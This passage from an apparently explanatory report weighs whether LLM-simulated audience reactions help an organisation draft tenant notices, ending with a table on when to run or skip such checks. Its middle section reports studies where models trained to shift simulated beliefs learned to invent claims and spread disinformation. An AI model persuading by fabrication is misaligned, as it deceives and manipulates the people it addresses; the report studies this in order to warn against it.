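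There is little direct evidence that simulations find objections people would otherwise miss. Explore-Generate-Simulate chose better messages in most of its scenarios, and Foresee and Act usually improved results against a simulated partner, but neither tested whether real people would have raised the same objections. The graduation evacuation is the most encouraging case, but there the people found the missing groups themselves when they reacted to the simulation.

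The results from Chen and colleagues are a reason for caution when the model itself names the group. If the model picks the wrong group half the time, an officer may worry about the wrong tenants. She should treat the model's answer as a reason to ask someone, and keep looking for groups that aren't on the list.

The association could test this with 20 old notices and the complaints that followed. A model would list ten objections to each notice without seeing the complaints, and a housing officer who hadn't worked on those notices would do the same. The association would then count how many of the real complaints each had predicted. It should also try the model without personas, because asking "What could go wrong?" may work just as well. If the model finds complaints that the officer misses, the check is useful even if the model also lists many objections that nobody made.

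### Choosing what people can't resist

A model that predicts reactions can also pick out harmful messages, as the vaccine test with GPT-4 showed. The risk grows when developers train an agent to change simulated people's minds. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a system that measures a simulated person's belief after every turn and rewards the persuader for changing it. A lie earns the same reward as a good argument if it changes the belief by the same amount.

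Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested a reward like this using records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small Qwen model, acting as prosecutor, used a fixed list of evidence to try to convince a larger one acting as juror. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much more likely the juror became to convict. When the juror started out 10% likely to convict, training raised the average gain for the smaller of the two main prosecutor models from 49 to 86 percentage points. Over the same training, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

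The prosecutor model also invented more claims in roles it hadn't trained on, such as selling a house or giving nutrition advice. Lying wasn't necessary for success, because some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonest ones. Teaching the model to recognise invented claims didn't reliably help on its own. Models played all the jurors, so the experiment can't show how many of the lies would have convinced people.

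*Moloch's Bargain* trained models on the sales texts, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred, and included a test on real people. In 925 comparisons, people chose one Llama model's new sales text over the old one 56.2% of the time. The share of that model's sales texts that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from lying.

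The change was larger in a Qwen model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which the paper reports as a 188.6% increase. For the Llama model, that share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misconduct increased in nine of the ten comparisons, but in most of them it started from a low level.

A reaction check doesn't usually train the agent, but an agent that writes 100 drafts and sends the one with the best simulated reaction is still selecting for the same thing as training would, though less strongly. The association can reduce the risk by using the simulation to reject harmful or confusing drafts rather than to search for the most persuasive one. It should settle the facts before the agent starts writing and have someone check the final notice against them. It can also ask whether it would be comfortable telling tenants how it chose the wording. It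 could easily tell them "We moved the phone number because people missed it," but not "We found that this sentence stops people like you from complaining."

### When to run, distrust or skip a check

These conditions are judgements based on the evidence so far, and good results on an organisation's own messages should override them.

| Situation | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake would be costly and hard to undo, and someone will read the objections | Run it alongside the usual review | Planners found missing groups after seeing the evacuation simulation |
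| The check has beaten simple records on many similar messages | Run it and keep scoring it | No model tested by Chen and colleagues beat the best simple method on individual answers |
| The drafts differ a lot and the aim is to change opinions | Run it, but don't trust the predicted size of the effect | In 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions tracked the real effects but were about twice as large |
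| The agent wants to know which group will object most | Distrust the answer | Sonnet picked the wrong group in at least half of the comparisons |
| Reversing the answer options changes the forecast | Distrust it | This changed about 10% of two Claude models' predictions on American attitudes, while repeating the same prompt changed 1% to 3% |
| The forecast is about people who are rarely online | Distrust it and ask some of them | Pew's digital twins did especially badly for this group |
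| The forecast is about a counterparty's later moves | Distrust it and plan again after each reply | Plans that worked in simulated Diplomacy often failed in the real game |
| No result would change the decision | Skip it | The value of the information is zero |
| The agent can quickly ask enough of the right people | Skip the forecast | GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on opinion questions and much less on pupils' answers |
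| The aim is to find the wording people are least able to resist | Skip it | Rewarding only a change in belief multiplied invented claims |
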